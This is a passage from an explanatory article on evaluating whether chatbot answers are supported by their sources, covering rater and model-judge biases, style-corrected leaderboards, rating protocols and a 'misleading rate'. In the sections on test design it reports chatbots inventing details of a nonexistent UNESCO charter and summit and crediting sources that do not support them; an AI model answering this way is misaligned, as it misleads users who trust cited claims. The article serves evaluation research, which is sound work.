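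There is little direct evidence on how well judges check such claims. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) comes closest. It tests whether replies to a group of users draw on details from earlier conversations. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged that a reply had used a detail, most of the human annotators agreed every time. The model missed about a third of the cases they recognised, but it ranked the three systems in the same order as they did. The test measured whether a reply used a memory, and a reply can do that while misreporting who said what.

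### Opinions, advice and small talk

AIS applies only to statements, so it doesn't cover greetings, questions or commands. Rashkin and colleagues left open how to evaluate systems that mix information with entertainment, and AIS can be a strict test of such mixtures. In Wizard of Wikipedia, just 15.6% of the understandable replies that people had written passed, even though the researchers tried to avoid small talk by sampling only replies that followed a question.

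How evaluators count sentences that need no source can greatly affect the score. Suppose a reply has six factual claims and four friendly remarks, and a source supports three of the claims. If the friendly remarks count as failures, the score is 3 out of 10, or 30%. If they count as passes, the score is 70%, and the chatbot can raise it further by adding more of them. Leaving them out gives 3 out of 6, or 50%, the only one of these scores that measures the share of factual claims that are supported. The evaluator can report the number of friendly remarks separately.

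One set of judge instructions in FACTS Grounding has a label for sentences that need no support, including opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. Q² skips questions that contain "I", "you", "my" or "your" for a similar reason. Such rules are useful but easy to apply too widely. "My doctor says this dose is safe" contains "my", but it also makes a safety claim that someone could act on.

A system can say "It's a lovely album" without a source, but "critics loved the album" needs one because it reports other people's opinions. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by the search assistant Perplexity and found that five were subjective, often because the system had copied a writer's opinion from Wikipedia and presented it as its own. For example, it repeated a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman without mentioning the journalist. Naming the journalist would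 have turned the opinion into a claim that a source could support.

Advice usually rests on facts that an evaluator can check. If a chatbot says "Take the train, because it's an hour faster than the bus", a timetable can support the claim about speed but not the recommendation, which also depends on how much the user minds paying more. Questions can also assume facts. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that evaluators could check these assumptions, so "Have you heard the sequel to *Wonderwall Music*?" would fail unless a source mentions a sequel.

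## How evaluators can keep plausibility and support apart

In AIS, annotators have to judge support and ignore whether an answer is true or relevant. Most people find it hard to judge one quality of a text in isolation, and an answer that reads well tends to get better marks for accuracy. Models that grade answers have a similar weakness. Separate scores for plausibility and support therefore require an evaluation designed so that neither judgement influences the other.

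### Raters who merge the criteria

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied how people use a detailed rating form. Three evaluators, all academics, rated 92 answers to 23 questions from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Two analysts rated the same answers before reading the evaluators' scores and comments.

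| Round | Questions | Example | Rating form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 about real events | A public health problem at the 2024 Olympics | A score from 1 to 5 on each named criterion |
| 2 | 7 about everyday problems | A passenger's rights when a bus is late | Scores from 1 to 5, with questions in place of the criteria's names |
| 3 | 6 designed to mislead | Changes in a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist | Yes or no to each kind of error, with a description |

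The evaluators often scored one criterion for reasons that applied to another. Their comments on correctness were sometimes about depth or consistency, and those on groundedness were about depth. This continued after the criteria's names were removed in the second round. According to Oliveira and colleagues, the evaluators filled in the form from a few overall impressions and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. They gave credit for long answers and for many references, even when the references were poor. In the third round, Gemini's answer included a correct statement that the UNESCO charter didn't exist, followed by a list of the charter's changes. None of the evaluators reported the contradiction.

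The study is small and partly qualitative. The evaluators belonged to the research team and worked at one university, and the analysts judged from the evaluators' comments which criteria they had confused. The questions, the form and the number of prompts all changed between rounds, so the study can't show that denser tasks made evaluators rely on surface cues. All the evaluators also reported being overloaded. The study provides some evidence that careful, educated raters can merge criteria, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

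Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested one surface cue. They had models summarise news articles, describe products and answer "how to" questions, with hidden instructions that made some outputs cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers then checked the outputs for seven kinds of error, including factual errors and inconsistency, which meant misrepresenting information in the request. An inconsistent news summary, for example, is unfaithful to the article. The researchers also checked some of the outputs themselves.

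| Tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' ranking of the three tones is uncertain, because they checked only about 60 outputs for each instruction and knew what they were testing. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, yet the pay rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of outputs. Many probably didn't check the facts and relied on tone instead.

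Bad impressions can also produce a halo effect, in which a judgement of one quality influences judgements of others. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that the model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, even though an irrelevant answer can be true.

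A correlation between two scores doesn't prove a halo effect. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) cites a correlation of 0.69 in machine translation between fluency and adequacy (how much of the original meaning a translation keeps). Raters may have confused the two qualities, or some translation programs may have been better at both. To find out which, an evaluator has to change one quality while keeping the other fixed.

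### Style bias in model judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with five model judges. Each judge compared two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with features such as headings and lists. The right verdict was always a tie, so any consistent preference was a bias:

style bias = share of verdicts for the formatted answer − share of verdicts for the plain answer

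A judge with no preference scores 0, and one that always picks the formatted answer scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, which might justify some preference. But two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

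Soumik also tried several corrections. The most successful had the judge score five criteria and reason step by step, then repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differed, the comparison counted as a tie. On a standard set of comparisons, this method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. But human preferences also depend on style, so closer agreement with them doesn't guarantee less style bias.

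Cues other than formatting also sway model judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites Wu and Aji's finding that such judges prefer eloquent but less accurate answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes evidence that they often confuse fluency with relevance. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a judge gave top marks for faithfulness to some replies that repeated the source's topic but that people considered weak or unsupported. It also marked down inferences that people accepted.

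Model judges may be no more prone to the halo effect than people are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the effect in essay marking and found no credible evidence that model judges showed more of it than trained human markers, but it did not settle the question.

### Correcting leaderboards for style

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by people's votes, so a model can rise in the ranking because of its style. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, published a correction. It adds style to the statistical model that turns votes into a ranking:

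log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (style of A − style of B)

Here w is the weight that voters give to a feature of style, which the program estimates from the votes. Because the formula accounts for style separately, the strengths rank models on answers of similar style. Arena's first version corrected for length, headings, bold type and lists. With the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added tone and emojis, which lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7's. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

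These corrections make votes a better measure of what people like apart from style. The votes still can't measure support, because a voter who never opened a source doesn't know whether it supports the answer. The corrections can also remove credit that a model deserves if its answers are longer because they are more complete.

Citations, like style, can win votes. In *Search Arena*, irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with users' votes as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in 12,249 votes by researchers, who could open the sources. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, and rose by 1.8 points with a similar increase in the variety of its sources.

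The researchers may have been less impressed by numbers because they had access to the sources, but they also knew more about the subjects than ordinary users do. Four model judges that couldn't open the sources favoured variety in citations more strongly than the researchers did. For these judges, an increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, depending on the judge.

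### A protocol for separate scores

An evaluator can prevent much of this confusion by controlling what each rater sees and does. Different people should rate plausibility and support, because one rating task affects the next. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked an output for particular errors gave overall scores more closely related to those errors. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a precedent from a competition for programs that turn restaurant data into sentences. The organisers had people rate naturalness with the data hidden and quality with the data visible, and collected the two ratings separately to make them less correlated.

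In this protocol, plausibility raters see the question and the answer but no source. They rate the answer's fluency and how likely it seems to be true. They also report whether they can understand it, as AIS annotators do before they see the source. Support raters see the source and rate only whether it supports the answer.

Model judges also need separate requests for fluency and support. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes a fluency prompt that tells the judge not to penalise "false, implausible, or unsupported claims". This instruction is useful, but models don't always follow the criteria in their prompts, so it is safer to withhold the source from the fluency judge as well.

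Support raters should read the question and the source before they see the answer, and write down what relevant information the source contains. Someone who reads the answer first may search the source for anything that seems to support it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that arguments written by language models change people's ratings of how plausible an answer is. Persuasive wrong answers had the same effect in Wen and colleagues' experiment. This evidence is indirect, since neither study compared the two reading orders. If the source is very long, raters can instead search it for the question's key terms before seeing the answer.

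A rater who judges a response to be supported should also have to mark the passage that supports it. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) tested this requirement on a related task in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, where crowdworkers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers gave only a verdict, while others also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to justify it. Requiring an extract raised the accuracy of individual workers' verdicts from 65% to 80%, even though the researchers ignored the extracts when calculating accuracy. When a second worker reviewed the verdict and the extract, accuracy rose to 85%.

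Looking for an extract probably made people read more carefully and made it harder to click through the task without reading. Relevance is easier to judge than support, because a page can be relevant to a claim it contradicts. Marking a passage should help at least as much with judging support, because that verdict depends on exact wording. When a claim's support is spread over several passages, as with the running times of three films, the rater should mark them all. A rater who finds no supporting passage can mark the closest one, so a reviewer can see what is missing.

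Raters also need a "cannot tell" option. Without one, a rater who can't follow a technical passage has to guess, probably from how the answer sounds. The rating form in *Play Favorites* (2025) has separate questions for correctness and faithfulness, and lets annotators say they don't have enough information to judge correctness. When judging support, raters should choose "cannot tell" if, for example, a page won't load or they don't understand the source. If they have read and understood the source and it doesn't mention the claim, they should mark the claim as unsupported.

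The evaluator should keep the answers that raters marked "cannot tell" and report how many there are. If raters find 60 of 100 answers supported and 30 unsupported, and can't tell for 10, the support score lies between 60% and 70%. A specialist can then check the 10 undecided answers.

Evaluators should report plausibility and support scores separately and never average them. Suppose one chatbot scores 90% for plausibility and 50% for support, and another scores 70% for both. Both average 70%, but the first gives its users more unsupported answers that they are likely to believe. Asking people for a single overall rating has the same drawback, because each person decides how much each quality counts. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, refusing to answer lowered people's overall ratings much more than factual errors or inconsistency did.

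### Changing one thing at a time

Before trusting the support scores, an evaluator can test the raters on answers whose correct verdict is known. One test presents the same claims in polished and plain wording. The polished version may well seem more plausible, but both versions have the same support. If support raters approve 78 of 100 polished answers and 66 of the plain versions, wording accounts for the 12-point difference. No rater should see both versions of an answer, so that nobody recognises the pair. Someone also has to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the claims, for example by dropping a "probably".

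The opposite test keeps the wording and changes a fact. If the source gives the release date of *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968, the evaluator can change "1968" in a supported answer to "1967". Few plausibility raters will notice, but every support rater should reject the answer. The evaluator can also leave the answer unchanged and give support raters the wrong source, such as a passage about *All Things Must Pass*. Raters who still approve the answer are relying on its general topic or what they already know. The substitute should be on a similar subject, because raters would easily spot the mismatch if the passage were about something unrelated, such as tax law.

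Evaluators can use similar changes to test the chatbot itself. On most questions, a chatbot that uses its source and one that answers from memory will give the same answer, because the source agrees with what the model learned in training. To tell the two apart, evaluators have to create cases where their answers should differ.

| Change | Expected from a system that uses its source | Expected from a system that only sounds as if it does |
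|---|---|---|
| Ask for the answer in polished prose, then in plain prose | The claims and their support stay the same | The polished answer contains extra details that the source lacks |
| Change one fact in the source and leave the other words alone | The answer changes to match | The answer keeps the original fact |
| Replace the source with one on a similar subject, or remove it | The reply points out that the information is missing, or answers without crediting the document | The reply gives much the same answer and still credits the document |
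| Ask a question that the source can't answer | The reply points out that the source doesn't give the answer | The reply supplies a plausible answer |

The test that compares polished with plain prose is the least conclusive of these, because asking for polish may also lead to longer answers. Hosking and colleagues noticed that their cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so contained fewer facts to get wrong. Evaluators should keep length fixed and report both the number of unsupported claims and the share of all claims that are unsupported.

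When evaluators change a fact in the source, a good system may flag the conflict with its training data. A reply such as "This document gives 1967, but the album came out in 1968" should pass because it shows that the system used the document. Items about invented people and products avoid this conflict because the training data doesn't cover them, but they make the test easier because no learned fact competes with the source. Both kinds of item are therefore worth using.

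An evaluator can test whether an answer depends on its source by removing the source or replacing it with another document. OpenAI deleted the charts from a set of questions and found that o3 usually answered anyway. Replacing the source is harder for the system because it still has a document to quote from. In both tests, the evaluator has to decide in advance whether the system may answer from memory, which depends on whether the question is about the subject or the document.

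The third round of *Plausibility as Failure* included questions that no source could answer. When asked about an imaginary UNESCO charter, LeChat replied that UNESCO had adopted it in May 2025 and described its main changes. Gemini described an imaginary summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, citing credible pages that covered related topics but not the summit. Gemini's reply about the charter began correctly and then went wrong, so raters have to judge the whole reply. A test like this should also include questions that the source does answer, because otherwise a chatbot that declined every question would get full marks.

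### A table of 100 answers

Suppose an evaluator collects 100 of a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions and has separate groups rate their plausibility and support. These results are invented:

| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Implausible | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The plausibility score is 80% and the support score is 65%. But users mostly act on answers they find plausible, so what matters to them is how many of those lack support:

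misleading rate = plausible but unsupported answers / all plausible answers = 25 / 80 = 31%

Nearly a third of the plausible answers have no source supporting them. Some of these 25 answers may be true, so this isn't the rate of false answers. They are misleading because they read as if a source supported them.

Evaluators should report the misleading rate because nobody can calculate it from the plausibility and support scores alone. If 80 of 100 answers are plausible and 65 are supported, between 45 and 65 must be both. That means between 15 and 35 of the 80 plausible answers lack support, so the misleading rate is between 19% and 44%. Averaging the two scores to get 72.5% doesn't narrow that range. To calculate the rate, evaluators need both ratings for each answer, though the two ratings can come from different people.

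In the table, 69% of the plausible answers have support, compared with 65% of all answers, so plausibility is only slightly informative about support here. Another 10 answers have support but seem implausible, and users may wrongly reject them. If the evaluator improved the chatbot's wording until all 100 answers seemed plausible, users would accept those 10, but they would also accept 10 more unsupported answers. The misleading rate would then be 35%.

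Evaluators should report the misleading rate with the table, because a chatbot that gave only four plausible answers out of 100, all of them supported, would have a rate of 0% and be nearly useless. They should also report the rate's margin of error. With 80 plausible answers, a rate of 31% has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, so two chatbots with rates of 31% and 25% might be equally good.

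### Cost, expertise and unnatural questions

Using two groups of raters costs more than using one. Because plausibility raters don't read sources, most of the expense is in checking support, which any evaluation of grounding has to do anyway. AIS annotators took over a minute for each chatbot reply, so having three raters check support for each of 300 replies would take at least 15 hours in total. Marking passages may add little time. In the study by Kutlu and colleagues, people who had done at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds with the extract and 27 without it. But the paper also describes an earlier study in which marking the important words in film reviews doubled the time.

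Model judges are much cheaper than human judges. Soumik paid between about $0.001 and $0.015 for each corrected comparison. Judging support would cost more because the judge has to read the source. An evaluator could have a model judge check every answer and people check a random sample. The sample should include answers that the model judge approved, since the judge's most serious mistakes will be among them.

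Ordinary raters may also lack the expertise to judge support. For example, a rater who doesn't know what a confidence interval is can't decide whether a clinical trial supports a claim. Raters don't need expertise to judge plausibility, which depends on the reader, so the best raters for it are people like the chatbot's intended users. A panel of cardiologists would find fewer wrong answers about heart drugs plausible than those users would.

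Good design can replace some of this expertise. *RankME* (2018) reports that better rating methods make people's judgements more consistent, and Kutlu and colleagues improved accuracy without restricting who could take part. But their workers judged ordinary web pages, and general education isn't enough, since the academics missed Gemini's imaginary changes. For medicine or law, the evaluator should hire specialists to judge support. In other fields, the evaluator can tell from the number of "cannot tell" verdicts whether specialists are necessary.

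The last objection is that users rarely give a chatbot a document with an altered date or ask about a charter that doesn't exist. A system could fail such tests and still serve its users well, or pass them because its developers had trained it on similar items. Evaluators should therefore calculate the misleading rate from real users' questions with their sources unchanged. They should use the altered items to find out why a system got its score, and report those results in a separate table.

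Many of these situations also occur in real use. Web pages change after a model's training ends, as in Walters and colleagues' questions about footballers' clubs. Uploads fail, and a search for a person can return pages about someone else with the same name. An evaluator can collect such cases from a chatbot's records and check whether the system behaves as it did on the artificial ones. If it handles artificially altered dates well but still repeats outdated facts when given the current page, the artificial items were too easy.
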